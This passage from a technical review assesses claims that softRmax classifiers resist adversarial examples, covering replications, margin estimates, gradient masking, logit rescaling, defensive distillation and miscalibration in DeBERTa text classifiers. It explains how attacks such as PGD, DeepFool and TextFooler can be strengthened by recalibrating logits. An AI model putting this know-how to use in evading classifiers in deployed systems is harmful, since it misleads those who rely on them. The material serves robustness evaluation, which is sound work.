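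Ingendaa reproduced neither half of Wang and Loog's result, although the two experiments are only loosely comparable. Under the average-sample attack, softmax kept 92.73% accuracy on MNIST, compared with an average of 24.99% in the original, so Ingendaa's version of the attack was evidently much milder. Ingendaa rescaled the pixel values before training, so an ε of 0.5 may be a smaller change than it would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

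On CIFAR-10, another attack nevertheless provides evidence of misdirection. The substitute attack reduced softRmax's accuracy to 41.18%, while the white-box attack, with full access to the network, reduced it only to 50.57%. For softmax, the white-box attack was stronger, as usual, reducing accuracy to 12.30%, compared with 44.09% under the substitute attack. The white-box attack thus missed adversarial examples on softRmax again, although the average-sample attack was too weak to reveal this.

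### The magnitude-margin ratio

Wang and Loog also looked for evidence about margins using the magnitude-margin ratio, which requires no attack. It compares a network's logit margin on a picture with how fast that margin can shrink as the picture changes.

Let M_z be the logit margin z_y − z_j, where j is the wrong label with the largest logit, and let w_y and w_j be the gradients of these two logits with respect to the picture. If the logits were linear near the picture, adding a change η would alter the logit margin by (w_y − w_j)·η. Dividing the size of this alteration by the logit margin gives

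r = |(w_y − w_j)·η| / M_z ≈ εmn / M_z,

where m is the average size of the gradient per pixel and n is the number of pixels. The last step uses Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate for a linear score. If r exceeds 1, the attack can use up the whole logit margin and flip the label. When two networks face the same dataset and the same budget, ε and n are equal for both, so Wang and Loog drop them and keep

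R = m / M_z.

A lower R suggests a larger input-space margin. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, present a closely related estimate of the ℓ2 distance to the boundary:

d ≈ min over wrong labels k of |z_y − z_k| / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₂.

Here R divides the logit gap by the gradient, so it is in effect the inverse of a distance. Jakubovitz and Giryes take the minimum over all wrong labels, whereas Wang and Loog use only the label with the second-largest logit, whose boundary may not be the nearest. For example, if that label's logit is 1 below the largest and the gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is about 1 away. Another label's logit may be 2 below the largest with a gradient difference of length 4, which puts its boundary only 0.5 away.

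Rescaling the logits does not change R, because it multiplies the gradient and the logit margin by the same number. For example, at x = 1 the one-dimensional classifiers σ(x), σ(20x) and σ(20(x − 0.9)) have logit gradients of 1, 20 and 20, and logit margins of 1, 20 and 2. Their R values are therefore 1, 1 and 10, and the inverses of these values, 1, 1 and 0.1, equal the input-space margins.

Gradient size alone would be no better a guide. Jakubovitz and Giryes trained MNIST networks to have small logit gradients and cut the average norm from 0.14 to 0.0315. Dividing the logits by a temperature of about 4.4 would reduce the norm as much without moving the boundary. R is unaffected by this division, but only if the temperature is the same for every input. If it varies between inputs, the temperature's gradient enters m and does not cancel.

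Wang and Loog plotted R for the test pictures of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and softRmax had lower ratios than softmax on all three. They give no averages, but the histograms that Wang reprints show how tightly softRmax's ratios cluster. The axis that counts pictures runs to about 200 for softmax and 5,000 for softRmax on CIFAR-100, about 400 and 2,500 on CIFAR-10, and about 1,750 and 2,500 on MNIST.

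Wang and Loog conclude from these ratios and the average-sample results that both causes contribute to softRmax's robustness. They attribute the average-sample attack's advantage over the white-box attack to conservativeness, and softRmax's remaining lead and lower ratios to larger margins.

The ratios are weaker evidence than they look. SoftRmax's advantage under attack was smallest on CIFAR-100, where the histograms show the greatest contrast. The histograms also include all the test pictures, but the formula assumes that the picture is classified correctly. Both networks got about 39% of the CIFAR-100 pictures wrong without an attack, and Wang and Loog don't explain how they treated those pictures.

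A more basic problem is that R describes the network only at the picture, while the boundary may lie well beyond the region where the logits are nearly linear. *Neural Expansion* (2026) includes the linear approximation's error in a similar formula for the distance along a fixed direction. If the total error at the boundary is below δ, the distance is at least (M_z − δ) divided by the sum of the two logits' absolute rates of change in that direction. This bound guarantees nothing when δ is larger than the logit margin.

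The error can be enormous if a network is flat around its data. For example, at x = 1, the earlier network with u = σ(100(x − 0.9)) and logits (1 − u, u) has a logit margin of almost exactly 1 and a gradient of about 0.009, so R implies a distance of roughly 110. The true distance is 0.1. The network with u = (x + 1)/2 has a ratio of 1 at the same input, which correctly implies a distance of 1. Judged by R, the first network would seem far more robust, although its true distance is a tenth as large. This is a concern for softRmax because its loss rewards a network for mapping all the pictures of a label to a single point, and a network that does this well is flat around those pictures.

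## What can the average-sample attack not show?

The average-sample attack only tests whether a boundary lies within reach in a direction that the attacker fixed in advance. It doesn't search for the nearest boundary, so softRmax's lead under this attack is weak evidence for the larger margins that Wang and Loog infer from it.

### One direction for each target

Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d. The shortest route to it is perpendicular to the boundary. A step at an angle θ to that route must have length d/cos θ to reach the boundary, which is twice the margin at 60° and 5.8 times the margin at 80°. At 90° no step reaches it. Sign steps under an ℓ∞ budget have the same problem. In the earlier example with pixel weights of 3, −2 and 1, adding ε to every pixel shifts the score a third as far as the best change does, so it needs a budget three times the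 margin.

The angle at which the attack approaches the boundary can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose network A has a margin of 1 and the attack approaches its boundary at 60° from the perpendicular, so its label flips after a step of 2. Network B has a margin of 1.5 and the attack approaches its boundary perpendicularly, so its label flips after a step of 1.5. An attack with a budget of 1.8 flips B's label but not A's, although B has the larger margin.

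Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, measured this angle for linear classifiers that tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. They compared the perpendicular to each boundary with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, the direction of the average-sample attack before it takes the sign. With strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the angle was about 4°, so a step along the difference would measure the margin almost exactly. With weak regularisation, it was about 83°, and the same step would overstate the margin eightfold. High accuracy does not rule out a large angle, since a classifier they trained on separately normalised pixels had a test error of 1.2% and an angle of 85.5°.

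The angle can grow so large because a boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data vary very little without relabelling many inputs. In an example from Tanay and Griffin, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs but shrinks the typical margin to about a sixth of its size. If the tilt is perpendicular to the difference between the class averages, a step along that difference reaches the boundary after almost the same distance as before, so the attack can't detect the loss of margin.

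An attacker who knew nothing about the classes would do far worse. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST picture, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 88° with the shortest route. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound on random changes near a flat boundary. If the margin is ε and the attacker draws changes uniformly from a ball of radius δ in n dimensions, the probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

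½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 784 and changes up to twice the margin, that is less than one in 10^49. Their experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes show the same gap. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test pictures. For each of those, they tried 2,000 random changes up to twice as long as the successful one and flipped only 0.17% of the pictures. Changes up to five times as long flipped 2.57%.

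The average-sample attack is better than random because the averages contain information about the classes. Its result does not show how much better, which depends on the dataset and the network.

### Average digits and average photographs

MNIST suits the attack unusually well because its digits are centred and similar in size, so the average 3 still looks like a 3. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the damaging pattern has no obvious relation to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin dispute this, pointing out that the weights of simple linear classifiers resemble the average 3 minus the average 7.

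Photographs of cats differ in pose, position, colour and background, so averaging them leaves a blur. The average dog is a similar blur, and the sign function turns every difference between the two, however faint, into a full-size change. Ingendaa's CIFAR-10 results are consistent with a weak attack, since the average-sample attack lowered accuracy by only about six points for both softmax and softRmax. An attack this weak could hardly reveal a difference in margins, so the similar drops are poor evidence that the two networks' margins are equal.

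The claim that the attack is "guaranteed" to avoid the tail also needs qualification, because the sign step doesn't follow the line between the two averages. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.01 in each of 100 others. With ε = 0.5, the attack moves a picture by half the gap in the first pixel, but also nearly 5 units sideways, into a region where neither class may have any data.

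A step towards the target's average in pixel space doesn't always bring the logits closer to the target's centre. For example, a softRmax classifier could have logits (1 − u, u), where the network computes u = 4x² − 3x from a single input x. The average inputs of the two labels are x = 0 and x = 1, and the network maps them to their centres, u = 0 and u = 1. An attack that moves the first input from x = 0 to x = 0.375 changes u to −0.56, which is further from the target's centre. The nearest boundary is in the opposite direction, at x = −0.14, so the attack misses an adversarial example. It also pushes the logits towards the tail, which Wang and Loog designed it to prevent. Their experiment doesn't measure how often trained networks behave like this.

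### Is the misdirection gradient masking?

Wang and Loog give three reasons for denying that softRmax relies on gradient obfuscation: its loss surface is smooth, extra BIM steps do not break the network, and the substitute attack is weaker than the white-box attack.

The first reason holds only under their narrow definition of masking, since Athalye and colleagues also count gradients that point in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) gives a small example with ordinary logits. The attack maximises the wrong label's logit minus the correct one's. At the starting point, the correct logit changes faster than the wrong one, so its gradient dominates and leads the attack to a point where the classifier is still right. Maximising the wrong label's logit alone would have moved the attack in the opposite direction, where it would have succeeded. The loss surface has no rough areas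 that could trap the attack, and a different attack loss fixes the problem.

If an attack's loss is a poor proxy for success, the attack may fail even when its optimiser always finds the highest value, so running more steps can't fix the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences and found that several evaluations had used such a loss. The softRmax loss has this flaw when there are more than two labels, as the earlier example with ten labels showed.

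Ten steps were also probably too few. When Ingendaa raised the number from 10 to 50 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, softRmax's accuracy fell from 50.97% to 26.28%, and softmax's fell from 6.32% to 0.57%. Ingendaa reads the remaining gap between the two as a strong sign that softRmax does not rely on obfuscation. But the extra steps removed almost half of softRmax's measured robustness, and Ingendaa doesn't report whether further steps would remove more.

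Such a figure can fall sharply under a stronger attack, as it did for one of the thirteen defences, an ensemble of diverse networks. Its designers had attacked it with ten steps of size ε/10, the same setting that Wang and Loog used for BIM, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three repetitions. They then reduced it to zero with a different kind of attack, which moves along the decision boundary.

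The third reason, about the substitute network, mostly holds for MNIST. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes the same comparison in a checklist, under which white-box attacks should outperform transfer attacks from a similar substitute. SoftRmax fails this check in the MNIST row for the digit 2. It also fails on both CIFAR datasets in Ingendaa's replication, narrowly on CIFAR-100 and by nine points on CIFAR-10.

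The white-box attack on softRmax may have taken only a single step, and a single large step can overshoot on any curved loss, with or without a cautious tail. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) says that even one-step FGSM should outperform a black-box attack when a network's gradients are sound. By that standard, the single step is no defense of softRmax, but overshooting is still a possible cause of the attack's failure. The softmax control doesn't exclude it, because the softmax network has a different loss surface.

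Checking where the surviving pictures' logits ended up would help to settle why they survived. If caution in the tail saved them, the logits should lie far from all the centres, or at least further from the correct one than before the attack. Wang and Loog measured confidence under FGSM on MNIST, but only for pictures that the attack had flipped. At an extreme budget of ε = 100, softmax gave its wrong answers a probability of 1, while softRmax stayed near chance. This confirms that softRmax is conservative, but doesn't show that conservativeness saved the pictures that survived smaller attacks.

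SoftRmax's robustness may still be partly real. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high white-box accuracy together with fair black-box accuracy indicates a mixture of masking and real improvement. Wang and Loog's MNIST figures fit that description, and their own explanation also combines the two. The dispute is mainly over whether misdirected gradients should count as robustness, and they shouldn't against an attacker who can choose another loss.

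### What the MNIST figures do establish

If all the attacks used the same ε, the average-sample results show that some white-box figures overstate softRmax's worst-case accuracy. The gap is largest for the digit 3, where the average-sample attack left an accuracy of 37.77%. Worst-case accuracy can be no higher than that, so the white-box figure is at least 13.96 points too high. Averaged over the ten rows, accuracy is 45.63% under the most damaging attack in each row and 52.02% under the white-box attack, so the white-box figures overstate worst-case accuracy by at least 6.39 points on average.

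The figures are much weaker evidence about margins. In the row for 3, softmax did worst under the white-box attack, which left 10.31% correct. Comparing each network under its own most damaging attack gives softRmax a lead of 27.46 percentage points. Each network's accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, but the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the true lead. The difference equals the true lead only if both attacks came equally close to the worst case.

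For softmax, the attack probably came close to the worst case. If each row stands for a target digit, a result of 10.31% means that almost no picture of another digit was still classified correctly. But the worst-case accuracy for softRmax could be anywhere from about 10% to 37.77%, so its true lead in this row is between roughly zero and 27.5 points.

Counting the pictures that survived both attacks would narrow that range without new attacks. A picture counts as robust only if it survives every attack, and the pictures that survived the white-box attack may not be the same ones that survived the average-sample attack. If survival under the two attacks were independent, only about 20% of the pictures would survive both. Wang and Loog report only the total for each attack.

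### Ingendaa's tests of the margin

The magnitude-margin ratio R can't show whether softRmax has larger margins, because it is a linear estimate made at a single point. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, makes a related objection to CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the change needed to fool a network. Gradient masking makes the score too large, and Goodfellow stresses that such an estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

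Ingendaa's thesis tests the margin claim more directly. It first repeats the FGSM and BIM experiments and adds Fashion-MNIST. The figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly.

| Dataset | Final function | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | BIM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax | 96.48 | 82.23 | 92.25 | 43.77 |
| MNIST | softRmax | 95.91 | 88.41 | 59.32 | 12.21 |
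| Fashion-MNIST | softmax | 36.71 | 15.54 | 47.46 | 6.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | softRmax | 60.30 | 39.59 | 63.53 | 28.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 25.57 | 20.18 | 6.32 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | softRmax | 59.92 | 47.20 | 50.97 | 21.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | softmax | 11.30 | 7.81 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | softRmax | 17.98 | 10.97 | 8.96 | 2.72 |

Ingendaa's results agree well with Wang and Loog's on CIFAR but not on MNIST, the only dataset on which Wang and Loog ran the average-sample attack. On MNIST, under BIM at ε = 0.1, softmax beat softRmax by 33 points in the replication, whereas softRmax led by 16 points in the original. Both networks also withstood FGSM far better than the originals had. Ingendaa standardised the pixel values, but found the same step in Wang and Loog's published code, so standardisation alone may not explain the discrepancy.

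Ingendaa then measured how large a change the white-box DeepFool and the black-box Boundary Attack needed to flip a label. Both attacks ran only on pictures the network had classified correctly. The table gives the average norm of the change as a percentage of the picture's norm, so a higher figure suggests a larger margin.

| Dataset | DeepFool: softmax | DeepFool: softRmax | Boundary Attack: softmax | Boundary Attack: softRmax |
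|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s | 16.3 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 10.3 |
| MNIST | 15.3 | 19.3 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.41 | 5.07 | 4.26 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.56 | 7.99 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.35 | 24.7 | – | – |

DeepFool needed larger changes to fool softRmax than softmax in every test. The Boundary Attack needed smaller changes for softRmax than for softmax on MNIST and slightly larger ones on Fashion-MNIST. Ingendaa also computed the mean squared change per pixel, and the order was reversed under that measure for Fashion-MNIST and for the 3s and 7s. On the full MNIST dataset, softRmax was easier to fool than softmax by both measures.

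Any change that flips a label gives an upper bound on the margin, so the attack that finds the smaller change gives the tighter bound. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's changes were little more than half as long as DeepFool's for softRmax, but only 14% shorter for softmax. DeepFool therefore seems to have overestimated softRmax's margin much more than softmax's, which is enough to explain softRmax's apparent lead. The comparison is rough because DeepFool ran on 10,000 images and the Boundary Attack on 500.

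SoftRmax's probabilities can't have affected DeepFool, because DeepFool uses the logits without evaluating the final function. A more likely cause is that the trained network's logits are more curved. DeepFool assumes that the boundary is nearly straight around the picture, much as R does, but it corrects its estimate by recomputing the gradients after each step. R has no such correction, so the MNIST result also weakens the evidence from the ratios.

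The CIFAR-100 result needs particular caution. DeepFool's average change was 18 times as long for softRmax as for softmax, but softRmax was only seven points ahead under FGSM at ε = 0.1. A few very large changes may dominate the average, which covers just 300 pictures, or DeepFool may have missed much closer boundaries. The Boundary Attack could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Ingendaa couldn't get useful results from it on either CIFAR dataset. The attack needed at least 45,000 steps even for the small greyscale pictures.

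Ingendaa concludes in the thesis that none of the black-box experiments shows a benefit from larger margins, and that the cautious tail is the main source of softRmax's protection against white-box attacks. Ingendaa still rejects gradient obfuscation as an explanation, based on the 50-step BIM test and Wang and Loog's theory. But the black-box results support that explanation if obfuscation includes misdirection by a smooth loss.

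Ingendaa acknowledges that details of the original targeted attacks were missing and that the CIFAR-10 network started from pretrained weights because training from scratch had failed. Even so, the replication removes much of the support for the margin claim on MNIST, though the question remains open on CIFAR.

### A similar defence and a better attack loss

Another defence built on distances to fixed centres shows what a better attack loss can do. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. Before training, they choose a centre μ_i for each label and spread the centres as far apart as possible. The network maps a picture x to a vector g(x), and training minimises

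½ ‖g(x) − μ_y‖²,

where y is the correct label. The classifier then returns the label with the nearest centre, as softRmax does.

Pang and colleagues' argument resembles Wang and Loog's. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the vectors outwards. The new loss instead gathers them tightly around the centres. Pang and colleagues expected these denser clusters to make the classifier more robust. They tested it with white-box attacks, transfer attacks, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, and random noise and rotations. They reported significant gains, even under what they called strong adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

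Tramèr and colleagues did not regard the evaluation as adaptive, because its attacks still maximised softmax cross-entropy. To compute that loss, the evaluation used the negative distances −‖g(x) − μ_i‖ as logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so softmax gave the top class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the gradient nearly vanished. Dividing the logits by a large constant cut the classifier's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Because the division does not move the decision boundaries, those six points of accuracy had come only from the classifier's high confidence.

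They then dropped cross-entropy altogether and, for each wrong label i, minimised ‖g(x) − μ_i‖², which pulls the picture's vector straight towards that label's centre. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. The same network had kept 24% under the original loss, so almost all of its measured robustness had come from the attacker's choice of loss.

The collapse of the Max-Mahalanobis classifier doesn't prove that softRmax would collapse too, because the former's extreme confidence hid its gradients, while softRmax's caution can misdirect an attack. But the same kind of attack applies to softRmax, with e_i in place of μ_i. In the example with logits (1 − u, u), an input at u = −0.2 escaped the gradient attack because softRmax's own loss pushed it left. The input's squared distance to the wrong centre is 2(1 − u)², which shrinks as u grows, so an attack that minimises this distance moves the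 input right and flips its label with the same budget of 0.8. Neither Wang and Loog nor Ingendaa tried this attack.

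## What happens when confidence is changed and the boundary is held fixed?

A tester can isolate the effect of confidence by changing only the function that turns a classifier's logits into probabilities. The tester then attacks the altered classifier and runs the resulting pictures through the original. If the new function keeps the labels in the same order, as a change of temperature does, both versions give every picture the same label. Any picture that fools the altered classifier therefore fools the original too.

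Both versions of the classifier have the same margins, so a difference in robust accuracy can come only from how the attack uses the probabilities. If the attack finds more adversarial examples for the altered version, it missed some for the original because of the original's confidence.

### Defensive distillation

The idea goes back to attacks on defensive distillation, a 2015 method for making networks hard to attack. The designer trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, such as 100, and records its probabilities for the training pictures. The designer then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities, and after training runs it at a temperature of 1.

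To give confident answers after the division by T, the second network has to learn logits about T times larger than usual. At a temperature of 1, the logits stay that large, so the network becomes extremely confident. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this effect on MNIST. The absolute values of a picture's ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

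Distillation at this temperature had cut the success rate of an earlier attack to 0.45%. That attack turns pixels fully on or off until the network gives the image the attacker's chosen label, and it fails if 112 pixels are not enough. It picks pixels by their effect on the logits and gives equal weight to logit changes of equal size. But raising a logit from −100 to −90 hardly affects the probabilities, while lowering the largest logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. The attack had this weakness on ordinary networks too, and the larger logits of a distilled network made it worse.

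Carlini and Wagner switched to the gradients of the softmax probabilities. The large logits made these gradients vanish, so the researchers divided the logits by T before applying softmax. They also simplified the rule for picking pixels. The new attack succeeded on 96.4% of pictures and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. Dividing the logits doesn't move the boundary, so the adversarial examples were already there.

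This early case doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because Carlini and Wagner changed several parts of the attack at once. They also note that the comparison with the ordinary network is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. But the three new attacks that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

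### Rescaling the logits of image classifiers

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) includes a cleaner test, which changes only the scale of the logits. It ran PGD at ε = 0.031 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

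Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace failures of this kind to rounding. If an attacker multiplies every logit by c, the part of the cross-entropy gradient that pushes a correctly classified picture towards its strongest rival label is

c(1 − p) · ∇(z_2 − z_1),

where z_1 and z_2 are the two largest logits and p is the confidence after the multiplication. As c grows, 1 − p shrinks exponentially and soon rounds to zero. As c approaches zero, the factor c makes the product small.

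Yu and colleagues set c for each picture to a number t divided by the gap z_1 − z_2. They treat the gap as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gap adds no misleading term of its own. With two labels, the product is largest at t ≈ 1.28, where confidence is about 78%.

Rescaling can also reveal problems other than excessive confidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10, which makes a classifier more confident. They studied three forms of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. One of them, GAIRAT, gives more weight to training pictures if PGD can change their predicted class in few steps. The figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. The first column gives the results from the original papers.

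| Training method | Logits unchanged | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

GAIRAT had looked the most robust of the three, but rescaling lowered its accuracy by almost ten points, whereas increasing PGD to 200 small steps had barely reduced its accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues say rescaling restores the gradients. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a larger gradient helps only if some entries had rounded to zero. Rescaling may also have lowered accuracy by changing the gradient's direction. With ten labels, raising the confidence makes the attack concentrate on the strongest wrong label instead of spreading across all nine.

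The same rescaling weakened the attack on the other two networks, so a tester who tried only a factor of 10 would have overestimated their robustness. Testers need to try a range of scales on each network and keep the most damaging result.

### An illusion of robustness in text classifiers

The most detailed experiments of this kind are on text. Text attacks replace words or alter characters while trying to keep the text similar to the original, because an attacker can't add a small number to a word. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran three attacks that replace words (BAE, TextFooler and PWWS) and one that changes characters (DeepWordBug). Their main target was DeBERTa, a neural network for text, which they trained to label Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative.

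One experiment changed only the temperature of the trained classifier. A low temperature raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%, and a very high one lowered it to 50.00007%, barely above an even guess between two labels. Neither change altered the predicted label of any review, so all three versions classified 88.96% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

They then tried to undo the change in two ways, as an attacker would. One was ordinary calibration, which chooses the temperature that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on a separate set of reviews. The other was a search for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. In both cases, they attacked the rescaled classifier and tested the resulting reviews on the defender's deployed version. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

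| Deployed classifier | Attacker's correction | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Overconfident | none | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Overconfident | calibration | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| Overconfident | search | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.90 | 21.06 |
| Underconfident | none | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
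| Underconfident | calibration | 31.52 | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
| Underconfident | search | 31.44 | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |

Overconfidence raised the measured robustness under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35% without changing any predictions. Once the attacker recalibrated, the figure returned to 17.82%, so the whole gain of 36.53 points was an artefact of the attack.

Underconfidence had a much smaller effect. It added about three points of accuracy under TextFooler and 12 under DeepWordBug, where overconfidence added 45. This matters for softRmax because its confidence is cautious. But the effect was larger on AGNews, a dataset of news articles with four labels, where underconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17% and overconfidence raised it to 84.79%.

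### Why extreme confidence disrupts the search

TextFooler and PWWS rank words by their influence on the classifier's output to decide which ones to change. Raina and colleagues compared the rankings for the baseline and overconfident versions of the Rotten Tomatoes classifier. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. They conclude that extreme confidence makes the signal used to rank words noisy.

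Rounding is a likely source of that noise. With two labels and exact arithmetic, changing the temperature can't change how edited reviews rank by the probability of the correct label. An attack that ranks words only by this probability would therefore produce the same ranking at every temperature. But if the probabilities all round to 1, the words tie and their order becomes arbitrary.

An underconfident classifier can preserve more of the signal that guides an attack than an overconfident one. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a confidence of 50.00007% is about 12 steps above one half. These steps are coarse, but an attack can still use them to tell which changes lower the confidence. This may be why overconfidence created the larger illusion of robustness on Rotten Tomatoes.

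With more than two labels, underconfidence can also change what the attack aims for. At a high temperature T, the probability of the correct label y among k labels is approximately

p_y ≈ (1/k) · (1 + (z_y − z̄)/T),

where z̄ is the average of all the logits. An attack that lowers this probability reduces the correct logit relative to the average. To flip the label, however, it has to bring the correct logit below the strongest rival. This difference could have contributed to the larger effect on AGNews, though Raina and colleagues did not test this explanation.

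### Why calibration failed on the underconfident classifier

Calibration restored the attack's effectiveness against the overconfident classifier but did almost nothing against the underconfident one. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find for the underconfident classifier because it lies between 0 and 1, whereas correcting overconfidence takes a temperature above 1.

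In their own measurements, the underconfident classifier's average confidence was 50.00007% before calibration and 50.00004% afterwards, so the method never calibrated it. A rough calculation suggests why. Confidence this low implies that the defender divided the logits by something like a million, so the attacker has to lower the temperature from around 1 to around a millionth. But the calibration loss is almost flat near 1, so plain gradient descent with their settings, a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps, would move the temperature by less than 0.0001.

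The direct search doesn't depend on that slope. Raina and colleagues observed that the classifier's robust accuracy is high when the attacker creates adversarial examples at a very low or very high temperature, with a single low region between. To choose a search direction, their program first multiplies the temperature by 10 and checks whether accuracy falls. It then narrows the range with Brent's method, a standard procedure for finding a minimum without gradients.

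Each value of Q requires a full attack on a validation set. Raina and colleagues used only DeepWordBug for the search, but the temperature they found also worked for the other three attacks. This temperature brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.82%, which confirms that the underconfident classifier's small gain was also illusory.

The search is slow, and an outside attacker would have to send many similar queries, which the classifier's owner might notice. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary calibration as a minimum for every robustness test. The result for the underconfident classifier shows that testers should also check that calibration has worked.

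They also tried Platt scaling, a form of calibration that adjusts the logits more freely. It was unstable and left the underconfident classifier's accuracy at 70.33% under TextFooler. Unlike a temperature, Platt scaling can change which label has the largest logit, so examples that fool the adjusted classifier may not fool the original.

### Accidental overconfidence

A designer can create the same illusion of robustness by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted DDi-AT, a recent form of adversarial training, from images to text. DDi-AT combines the gradients from several adversarial examples and rescales the result to length 1 before each training step. The resulting classifier had an average confidence of 99.97%. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.54%, but this fell to 18.36%, about half a point above the baseline, when the attacker calibrated the classifier first.

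Rescaling the training gradients caused the overconfidence. When Raina and colleagues shortened only the gradients above a certain length, average confidence fell to 97.16%. When they added the rescaling to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, confidence rose to 99.96% and accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose to 47.22%. Calibration reduced that accuracy to 18.79%.

Some gains remain after calibration. Raina and colleagues trained a DDi-AT classifier with seven search steps per training example instead of three. Calibration reduced its accuracy under PWWS from 40.06% to 31.21%, still well above the baseline's 20.42%. It had almost no effect on networks trained with other forms of adversarial training that don't use the rescaling. The test can therefore distinguish illusory gains from those that at least survive a change of temperature.

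A transfer attack would have been a poorer test. Adversarial examples that TextFooler made for the baseline left the DDi-AT classifier with 52.47% accuracy, only four points below its accuracy under direct attack. A tester who relied on this black-box check could have concluded that most of the robustness was real.

### Does training at a high temperature give genuine robustness?

Raina and colleagues also propose their own defence, which is to train the classifier at a high temperature and run it at a temperature of 1. This resembles defensive distillation without the first network. It inflates the logits in the same way, so they calibrated the classifier before attacking it. The results below are for the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, and both networks were trained with the rescaled gradients.

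| Training temperature | Attacker's correction | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calibration | 32.40 | 18.79 | 21.36 | 21.11 |
| 200 | none | 38.87 | 56.62 | 61.01 | 67.20 |
| 200 | calibration | 35.83 | 26.83 | 31.49 | 35.18 |

Under TextFooler, calibration removed about 30 points of an apparent 38-point gain. Raina and colleagues call the remaining eight points genuine robustness. They tentatively suggest that training at a high temperature pushes the logits of different labels further apart, which makes it harder for an attack to change the prediction.

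Calibration rules out only one artefact, a badly chosen overall scale. It doesn't measure the margin, which is how much a review must change before its label flips, and larger gaps between logits are no evidence of larger margins. The gain that remains after calibration could come from a better boundary or from these four attacks being worse at searching this network.

The gain also varied between datasets. On AGNews, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%, although it helped when Raina and colleagues trained on only about a tenth of the data. On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, the same change made almost no difference under TextFooler.

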